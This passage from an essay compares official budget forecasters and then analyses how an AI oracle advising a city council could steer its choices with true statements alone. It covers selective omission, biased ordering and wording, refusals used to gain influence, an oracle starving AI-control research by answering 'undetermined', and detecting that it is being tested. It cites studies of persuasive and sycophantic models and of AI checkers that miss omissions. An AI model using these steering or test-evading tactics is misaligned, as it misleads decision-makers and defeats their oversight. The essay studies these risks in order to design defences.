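The OBR works under a much tighter restriction. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the office to take account of any government policies that bear on its work, but the office "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". The ban covers even alternatives written by other people, whereas an evaluate-only oracle could forecast any plan written by a person. The OBR may still study what would happen if, for example, the population aged faster than expected, because that is not a policy.

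The OBR can't cost opposition parties' manifestos. Its *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* explains that doing so would require a change in the law. Parliament discussed the idea in 2014, and a Treasury review recommended against it in 2015.

The OBR evaluates only the government's plans, so voters can learn from it whether those plans add up, but not whether a rival plan would do better. The government can still revise its plans in response to an official forecast, so the ban on evaluating other parties' plans mainly denies those parties the same chance. But the ban also keeps the OBR out of election campaigns and helps it avoid many of the arguments that the Dutch forecasters have every few years.

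### Fitting a manifesto to the model

The CPB first costed manifestos in 1986, for three parties, in a 25-page report. In 2021 it costed 1,457 measures from ten parties in three months, and the report ran to 370 pages. Parties can also ask about large reforms before the formal costing begins. Seven did so in 2021, which added so much work that the CPB decided to limit the practice.

Several people told Overvest and colleagues that parties adjust their measures to suit the costing, which the Dutch call "gaming". The CPB replies that this isn't necessarily bad. If its models describe the economy well, a party that seeks a better result will end up with a better policy. Gaming becomes a problem when a party exploits something unrealistic in a model. Suppose the model exaggerated how many people would take a job in response to a certain tax credit. Every party would then have a reason to promise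 the credit, much as a machine that had learned from the road oracle's forecasts would put painted markings in every plan.

The CPB tries to prevent this by checking whether results are realistic and repairing weak points in its models. It has also made some results less precise by showing the long-term economic effects of each party's plans as arrows in the 2021 report, instead of the numbers it had used before. A party can't fine-tune its plans to gain a tenth of a percentage point if it will only see an arrow. But readers can't tell a large effect from a middling one, and a party just short of an extra arrow still has a reason to adjust its plans to get it.

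Critics also complain that gaming makes policy more complicated. Dutch politicians pay close attention to forecasts of how each income group's purchasing power will change. If a plan leaves one group slightly worse off, they can add a small allowance to raise that group's figure, and after enough allowances hardly anyone understands the tax system. The CPB changed how it presents these forecasts in 2019, partly for this reason.

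Some parties also submit a policy they don't really support, or leave out one they do, so the costing describes a programme they don't quite intend to carry out. Journalists and party members can spot differences between this programme and the party's real plans, which limits how much the two can differ. The council would avoid this problem if it adopted the exact text whose effects the oracle had forecast.

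The forecasters also decide which measures parties may include in their proposals. The CPB roughly checks whether each measure is legal and feasible. Parties complained that it had been too cautious and had excluded or weakened some of their ideas, while ministries thought it had sometimes been too lenient. Measures also generally have to be permanent. One party left out a temporary measure because it believed the rules forbade it, but the CPB then accepted such a measure from another party.

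A costing can also make an unknown effect look like a forecast. In its 2020 study of options for health care, the CPB marked many effects as unknown. When parties included measures with unknown effects in their plans, the costing gave them a budget effect of zero. An oracle that returned probabilities could have spread its forecast across several outcomes, which would have shown readers that the effect was uncertain.

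### Why parties take part, and why some stopped

Despite these complaints, nearly everyone Overvest and colleagues interviewed valued the costings. A party taking part must turn its promises into specific measures. The CPB assesses every programme against the same economic assumptions, so a party can't make its budget add up by assuming faster growth than its rivals do. Ministries and journalists keep using the report after the election, as do parties negotiating a coalition agreement. The interviewees came from parties and ministries, most of which work with the CPB, so they may view the costings more favourably than the average voter, who finds the report hard to follow.

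The costings can also expose promises that no government could keep. Before the 2023 election, Coen Teulings, a former head of the CPB, complained that parties were promising free childcare and hundreds of thousands of affordable homes while the country was short of workers. *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (DutchNews.nl, 2023) reports his complaint and that several parties had declined to have their plans costed.

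The parties that refused included the farmers' party BBB, the Socialist Party, the minority rights party Denk and the far right. The Socialists and Denk had taken part two years earlier. The Socialist leader didn't want to argue over a percentage point of economic growth, and the Party for the Animals objected that not everything of value can be expressed in money. Pieter Omtzigt, an independent member of parliament who also stayed out, had long argued that the CPB was too dominant in policymaking.

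A party with implausible plans has an obvious motive to give reasons like these. The objection about money is still fair, and it is hardest to answer when a party wants something the costing doesn't measure. Parties did not obviously lose votes by staying out. The far-right PVV, whose plans the CPB had not costed, won the most seats that November. A costing that parties can refuse puts less pressure on their plans than a CBO estimate does, and does less to expose impossible promises.

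### Education as a cost

The longest-running Dutch complaint is that the costings included what a party would spend on education and research but not what the country would gain. Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* traces this complaint to 2013. Hans Clevers, then president of the Dutch academy of sciences, pointed out that an eight-year-old who gets four more years of schooling is still twelve at the end, and so has no economic value in the forecast.

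Suppose a party can spend €1 billion on either better schools or a tax cut. Both add the same amount to the deficit, but the costing shows a gain in purchasing power from the tax cut and no benefit from better schools. Even if every number is correct, a party that wants to look good in the report will choose the tax cut.

Nobody has measured how much Dutch parties cut education for this reason. Mirjam van Praag, an economist who led an academy committee that gave advice on the subject in 2023, believes it led them to invest too little. Mark Rutte, then prime minister, accepted the academy's criticism, but there was no agreed way to put a figure on the benefits.

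For the 2025 election the CPB added a row for "human capital", again with arrows. GroenLinks–PvdA, D66 and Volt each got two upward arrows, and the VVD got one downward arrow. In adding the row, the CPB accepted that an effect can belong in the report even if its models can't calculate it. Van Praag said this partly solved the problem. The arrows cover education and training. They leave out the effects of health and labour market policy on people's skills, students' personal development, education's contribution to democracy, and plans to admit fewer foreign students, many of whom stay in the country to work.

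Parties could game the new row too, by looking for the cheapest way to earn an upward arrow. That still seems better than a report that shows school spending only as a loss.

### Savings that the American rules leave out

The missing benefits in the Dutch case were hard to calculate, but CBO leaves out some savings that it has already calculated. *Spending Money To Make Money* (Levy 2018) examines two of the guidelines that govern CBO's estimates. If Congress gives an agency more money to catch fraud or collect unpaid taxes, CBO has to count the spending but not the money the agency would recover.

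In 2011, for example, CBO estimated that an extra $4 billion for checking whether people still qualified for disability benefits would save $12 billion. The table shows how that increase and an equal cut would appear in a score, assuming the cut would lose as much as the increase would gain.

| | Expected effect on the deficit | Effect that counts in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $4 billion more on checks | Falls by $8 billion | Rises by $4 billion |
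| Spend $4 billion less on checks | Rises by $8 billion | Falls by $4 billion |

A committee that needs to find savings can improve its score by cutting tax enforcement, even if the cut increases the deficit. By some estimates, certain kinds of enforcement bring in as much as nine dollars for each extra dollar spent. Yet Congress cut the federal tax agency's budget by 15 per cent between 2010 and 2016, and by 2014 the agency had a backlog of 900,000 checks. Mochoruk and Sheiner (2015), in *CBO Scoring of Health Legislation*, raise the same problem with health care fraud and ask whether this problem keeps useful measures from becoming law.

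The guidelines also affect what people propose. CBO may count the savings if Congress gives an agency new legal powers, so lawmakers have a reason to grant powers instead of money. Levy argues that agencies end up with broad authority and too few staff to use it.

The guidelines can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of politicians dislike the tax agency for other reasons. Since the 1990s Congress has sometimes set aside extra money that it could spend only on enforcement, which should have removed much of the problem. This worked at first, but later Congresses often left the money unused or cut enforcement anyway. Levy partly blames weak political support, which better forecasts would not have done much to fix.

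CBO may now describe such effects alongside its official estimate. A lawmaker who reads the whole document can learn that the checks would pay for themselves, but the total that counts towards the budget limits stays the same.

### Who chose what to leave out

Levy doesn't blame CBO for this. The budget committees of Congress largely wrote the guidelines, and CBO staff told him that the office had no position on whether to count the savings. Sarin also holds Congress responsible for the ten-year window, which she thinks works against progressive policies. Money spent on young children, for example, looks like pure cost because they won't be earning within ten years. A commentary by EPPC (2017), a conservative think tank, found CBO's staff unbiased and blamed the budget process, in which Congress can influence the assumptions that CBO must use. Critics with such different politics would probably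 have noticed if the forecasters favoured one side.

In the Netherlands, the forecasters are more responsible for what their estimates leave out, because the CPB sets its own rules about which measures to accept and which effects to show. It chose to omit the benefits of education and to enter unknown effects as zero. Edwin van de Haar, who was the CPB's executive secretary, concluded that its influence extends to setting policy agendas and targets. An insider may overrate his own institution, but Omtzigt, one of its sharpest critics, says much the same. The CPB could have this influence without acting in bad faith. It left out the benefits of education, for example, because it couldn't calculate them.

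Parliament bars the OBR from considering alternative policies, but the OBR has complete discretion over its methods and judgements. The proposers alone cause some of the damage. The House would have had a reason to move the doctors' payments into another bill no matter how good CBO's forecasts were or who had written its rules.

Who can undo a choice depends on who made it. Congress could easily repeal its two guidelines, but members who want a smaller tax agency benefit from keeping them. The Dutch academy had to persuade the forecasters, and more than ten years passed between the first complaints and the new arrows.

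A council that writes its own list of outcomes is in the same position as Congress. If it leaves out serious injuries, anyone who reads the column headings can notice and demand another column. Under the proposal by Hudson and colleagues, competing forecasters would choose the outcomes. That might have put education into the Dutch costings much sooner. But the council would then be closer to the position of the Dutch parties, and would need someone outside the contest to ask which effects both forecasters had left out.

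## Steering with true forecasts: what an oracle shows and leaves out

The CPB left the benefits of education out of its costings because it couldn't calculate them, but an oracle could leave things out on purpose. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that an oracle could push human development in one direction just by answering "undetermined" to certain questions.

Suppose a government asks its oracle every year which of a hundred research projects would succeed, and funds those with good forecasts. If the oracle answers "undetermined" whenever a project might help people control AI, those projects lose their funding. People would struggle to show that these answers were false, because nearly every question about the future is undetermined to some degree.

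The oracle can also choose which consequences to mention, in what order and in how much detail. Steering of this kind is harder to catch than the false forecasts about untried options that occur in decision markets, because a council that checked every statement against later events would find them all correct.

### Room for three effects out of six

Suppose the council is choosing between two designs for its main street. It scores each effect of a design from −3 to +3, and the oracle's briefing can list up to three effects per design.

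| Effect on | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | +3 | +3 |
| Air quality | +2 | +3 |
| Bus times | +1 | +2 |
| Shop takings | −1 | −3 |
| Parking | −2 | −3 |
| Cost | −1 | −3 |
| Total | +2 | −1 |

Design A is better overall, but an oracle that favoured B could report only that B would reduce injuries, clean the air and speed up the buses, while A would hurt the shops, remove parking and cost money. On those effects B scores +8 and A scores −4, so the council picks the worse design even though every statement is true.

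For each design, the oracle can choose three effects from six in 20 ways, so it can write 20 × 20 = 400 different briefings. Choosing one of them amounts to about 8.6 bits of selection. B, the worse design, comes out ahead in 134 of the 400 and ties in another 30. An oracle that chose effects at random would therefore put B ahead about a third of the time, so a misleading briefing doesn't prove that the oracle meant to mislead.

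A careful oracle would also avoid anything as lopsided as +8 against −4. It could report B's effects on injuries, air quality and cost, and A's effects on injuries, shops and cost. Both designs then seem to have benefits and drawbacks, but B still leads by 3 to 1.

Even if the oracle must give one benefit and one drawback of each design, it can still steer the choice. It can pair B's effect on injuries with B's cost, for a score of 0, and A's effect on bus times with A's effect on parking, for a score of −1.

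A rule that the oracle must report the three largest effects works better. A then scores +3, and the oracle can at most bring B level with A. But somebody has to decide what counts as one effect. If the oracle splits shop takings into cafés, clothes shops and market stalls, and also divides parking and cost into thirds, each resulting drawback is too small to make the list. B then leads by 8 to 6, even though the oracle has divided both designs' effects in the same way.

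An oracle could also steer the council using the original table of road deaths. The junction plan is the most likely to keep deaths below 20, but it is also more likely than the speed plan to result in 30 or more. The plan could look like the best choice if the oracle mentioned only the first fact, or reckless if it mentioned only the second.

### What a sceptical reader can work out

Leaving out information steers readers less effectively if they ask why it is missing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately in 1981, showed how far such suspicion can go. Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10. Each can prove their goods' quality for free or stay silent, but can't lie. If a buyer assumes that a silent seller's goods are average, at 5.5, sellers with goods of quality 6 or more gain by proving it. The remaining silent sellers average 3, so those with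 a 4 or a 5 speak up too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to speak, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller has the worst goods.

The same reasoning can protect a councillor who knows the six headings and that the oracle favours B. She assumes the worst possible scores for B's three missing effects, which lowers its total from +8 to −1. She assumes the best possible scores for A's, which raises its total from −4 to +5, so she chooses A.

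She can't do this if it has never occurred to her that the design affects shop takings. Even mechanics didn't fully allow for the branches missing from a fault diagram. An oracle far more capable than its readers may know of effects that none of them has heard of. They may also not know which plan it favours, so they can't tell whether to suspect it of leaving out benefits or drawbacks. Scepticism gives the least protection in unfamiliar fields, where people would most want an oracle's help.

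Some evidence suggests that people do discount one-sided advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away. Each person said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI, a more flattering one, or none. The ordinary AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to an AI. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the one-sided arguments to push people further apart.

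The more flattering AI brought people together less, but it did not push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have learned to allow for the usual amount of flattery but not for any extra. This is encouraging for a bias people have met many times, but less so for an oracle that steers everyone towards design B, because nobody would have had a chance to get used to the steering.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that a persuader can influence even a rational reader who knows how the persuader chose the evidence. Suppose 30 of every 100 road plans would work, and the council adopts a plan only if it has at least an even chance of working. Without more information the council adopts none, and with a perfect test it would adopt the 30 good ones. An oracle that optimizes for the number of plans adopted can choose a weaker test that passes all 30 good plans and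 30 of the 70 bad ones, then report every result truthfully. Half of the 60 plans that pass will work, so the council adopts all 60.

A rational council can't lose much this way, because it could always ignore the test and, by its own standard, 30 successes and 30 failures are no worse than adopting nothing. But it does lose the chance to adopt only the plans that work. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies this theory to AI and finds that partial disclosure often persuades better than revealing everything or nothing. Stronger models were substantially more persuasive in its experiments.

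Real readers are easier to sway than purely rational ones because they also respond to wording. A purely rational reader would treat a 30 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 70 per cent chance that everyone dies as the same forecast, but many people do not. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds this sensitivity to wording to the theory.

### Experiments on order and wording

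Some of the first large experiments on order used search engines. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, according to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They gave people the same web pages in different orders and reported in 2015 that a ranking biased towards one candidate could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. A later replication, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, puts the shift as high as 80 per cent in some demographic groups.

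People who search the web often read only the first few results, but a councillor can easily read all nine numbers in a small table. Order should therefore matter much less in the table than in search results, but it should matter more if the oracle returns a long report.

A language model given a goal tends to change the order and wording of the facts more than which facts it includes. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses 160 scenarios in which a person faces a decision, such as whether to join a health insurance plan. Each scenario has three facts for the option and three against it. Twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning, summarised the facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then in the role of someone with an interest in the result, such as an enrolment specialist, but without being told to mislead.

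| | Neutral instructions | With a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts included | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Unfavourable facts included | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| Summaries with all six facts | 96.8% | 92.9% |

A reader who checked these summaries for completeness would find little wrong. But when the models had a goal, they put a favourable fact ahead of an unfavourable one roughly 11 percentage points more often. Their wording also shifted towards the goal by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. One model described the insurance plan's maximum yearly cost as "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in certain emergencies, and the model called this an "emergency safety net".

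Giannouris and colleagues also checked whether people found such summaries misleading. Annotators compared the two summaries in each of 50 pairs, the 25 with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. They judged the summary written with a goal more misleading in 56 per cent of cases for the high-scoring pairs and 14 per cent for the low-scoring ones. The study did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision, and several of the models were small. The shifts are not inevitable, since they were close to zero in legal scenarios for most models.

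### Persuading people with accurate claims

Experiments on conspiracy theories provide evidence on what selective truth does to people's beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, an older model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, with 818 people, the researchers also told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one lowered it by 11.0.

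The accuracy rule removed nearly two-thirds of the effect. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its original effect. It persuaded people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out their context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. About 6 per cent of its claims were still false, so selective use of true claims may not explain all of the remaining effect. But belief also rose by about five points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations.

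An evaluate-only oracle has much less room to steer the council than a chatbot that can make dozens of claims. If it returns only the nine probabilities the council asked for, it can't choose what to emphasise. It gains that choice when the council asks it to explain them.

### Whether warnings help

Noticing a bias does not necessarily protect people from it. In one of the search experiments, the 8.6 per cent of people who recognised that the results were biased moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others. They may have differed in other ways, perhaps by paying more attention to the results, so this doesn't show that a warning would backfire.

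Specific corrections work well. After each conversation in which an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and had it rebut its own false claims. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its level before the conversation. But this kind of correction needs a false claim to rebut. If an oracle has misled the council using only true statements, someone has to know what it left out and supply it.

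Open refusals can also affect how people treat later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed eight financial decisions by each of 455 people, all of whom had an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the adviser's choice on the last two decisions.

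| | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financial experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the others was small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Although the refusals carried no information, the self-rated experts became more willing to follow the advice they did get. Part of the reason may be that people who got no refusals received less useful advice instead, which sometimes recommended switching from one good option to another. If the finding holds for councils, an oracle could gain influence over important questions by declining a few unimportant ones, especially with councillors who trust their own judgement.

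### Omissions that nobody intended

An oracle can also leave out facts because of how its developers trained it or what kind of answers its users prefer. These omissions may look just like steering, but the oracle isn't choosing facts to bring about a particular decision.

Training that rewards chatbots for pleasing human raters can make such omissions more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimated how much different kinds of misleading statement reduced the benefit users got from a model's advice. After this training, the harm from true but selective statements rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making them the most harmful of the four kinds examined, worse than unverified claims. Raters can't easily tell what a pleasant, accurate answer leaves out.

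A user's preference for short answers has a similar effect. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, such as where to run a generator. Each decision had two or three facts that could change it or protect the user. In one version, the model's stored notes about the user included "Prefers short, simple answers".

| | Answers missing a vital fact, no stored preference | Answers missing one, short answers preferred |
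|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78 and 96 per cent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The models also made more decisions for their users when they had the stored preference. On 20 questions where the answer depended on what the user valued, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off 38 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek 33 per cent. Without the stored preference, almost no answers did this. AI systems wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but the increase appeared in all five models.

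Short answers can still be safe. One 23-word answer from Gemini included a warning to keep the generator at a distance. When Cahyono told models never to leave out vital facts and to say when they had left out details, they mostly followed only the second instruction. In the hardest version of the test, Gemini's silent omissions fell from 54 to 5 per cent of answers, but the share missing a vital fact fell only from 68 to 58 per cent. Four of the five models restored more of the content when they first listed what the user had to know, without seeing the user's preferences, and then simplified it.

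The council could try to tell deliberate steering from bad habits by asking about the same plans again after it has voted. An oracle that omits facts because it has learned to be brief should omit much the same ones again, while one that omitted them to influence the vote no longer has a reason to. But a capable oracle might realise that the council was testing it, so similar answers before and after the vote would be weak evidence of honesty.

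Better training might correct the bad habits, but *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* points out that an oracle has to choose among possible explanations, and that its designers have to specify the criteria for that choice. If they reward it for giving people accurate beliefs about the relevant consequences, somebody still has to decide which consequences are relevant. If they reward it for how well things turn out, it may earn more reward by telling the council something false that leads to a good result.

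### Asking the same questions about every plan

The council can avoid much of this by leaving the oracle nothing to choose. Suppose the briefing on the main street must cover the same three headings for both designs. The oracle then chooses from 20 possible briefings instead of 400, which is 4.3 bits of selection instead of 8.6, and B leads in only two of the 20. If people also pick the headings before the oracle sees the designs, it has nothing left to choose.

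People can still choose the wrong effects to ask about. A council that asked only about injuries, air quality and bus times would see B ahead by 8 to 6, even if the oracle did nothing to favor B. Staff can also learn from the fixed table which effects to improve and which they can safely neglect, as Dutch parties did from the CPB's indicators.

The rule should also cover refusals. An oracle that knows little about the patrol plan doesn't need to refuse, because it can show the council its uncertainty by giving the three outcomes nearly equal probabilities. But forbidding all refusals would stop Scientist AI from withholding answers that might lead to harm, which is a useful safeguard. As a compromise, the council could let the oracle refuse the whole menu but not an individual plan. The oracle then couldn't use a refusal to favour one plan over another, although it could still favour doing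 nothing.

A table that covers every effect can become too long to read. With three plans, 50 effects and three bands for each effect, the oracle returns 450 probabilities. Councillors will look at a few or ask for a summary, and whoever writes the summary decides what stands out. A single instruction to avoid biased wording and omissions helps a model write a fairer summary. In tests by Giannouris and colleagues, the instruction cut the shift in wording from 0.18 to 0.07 in one small model and from 0.23 to 0.09 in another.

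Ordinary software could do better by putting the numbers into fixed sentences. It could also shuffle the order of the effects for each councillor, so that none always comes first. The document would be dull, and it would be awkward to discuss because everyone's copy would be different.

The greatest drawback of a fixed table is that it can't show effects its writers didn't anticipate. Suppose the speed plan would delay ambulances enough to kill more people than it saves on the roads. The council's table counts only road deaths, so even an honest oracle that predicted the deaths from these delays could not report them. People are likely to leave gaps like this, as the business students did when they listed their aims.

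The council could add a line for each plan in which the oracle names the most important effect missing from the table. This would give the oracle back some control over what the council sees. If it can choose from about a thousand possible effects for each of three plans, the extra lines carry about 30 bits in total. It might report that the speed plan would delay ambulances but omit that the junction plan could delay them even more.

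A better procedure is to treat the surprise as a new question. When the oracle mentions ambulances, the council adds deaths from ambulance delays to the table and asks for a forecast under all three plans. The oracle still chooses which surprises to raise, but it can no longer raise one for a single plan alone. This takes an extra round, during which the staff should not redraft the plans. For most decisions, learning about effects like the ambulance delays seems worth the extra round.

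### A second oracle that looks for gaps

The council could also ask a second oracle what the first one left out. Current AI systems are poor at spotting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, started with accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, removing a fact from some and adding or changing one in others. They then tested eight ways of having an AI model check a note against the transcript. The success rates below are for telling the flawed note from the accurate one, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

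| Flaw in the note | Success rate across the eight designs |
|---|---|
| Added or changed fact | 79–94% |
| Missing fact | 50–63% |

Fox and colleagues think this happens because a missing fact leaves no text for the model to examine. Changing the instructions or having several models vote hardly helped. Having the model list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 37 per cent of the notes with something missing and raised false alarms on about 6 per cent of the good ones. That is useful, but it still misses most omissions. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

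Other tests support the same conclusion. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that ordinary models missed many misleading omissions in previews of news stories, while models that reason at length caught more but also raised more false alarms. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a checking model needs the material the text was based on, and that similar material can make its checking worse. When researchers put a correct summary beside a news article, the checker lost 82 per cent of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

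This is a serious difficulty for forecasts, because there is no record of 2028 to check. The second oracle would have to work out the effects of each plan itself, which roughly doubles the work. If it learned from the same data as the first, it would probably overlook the same things. The council would do better to ask it about a long list of specific effects, one at a time, than to ask whether anything is missing, though people would again have to write that list.

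Two oracles with opposite aims could reveal more. Suppose one gains if the council picks design A, the other gains if it picks B, and each has room for three effects of each design. The first shows A's benefits and B's drawbacks, and the second shows B's benefits and A's drawbacks. Together they reveal all twelve effects, so the council can see that A is better without working out which oracle favours which design.

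To get this, the council has to give both oracles a stake in its decision, which Scientist AI was designed to avoid. The oracles' interests must also conflict. If both would gain from the city relying more on oracles, neither would have an incentive to point out that a design had this effect.
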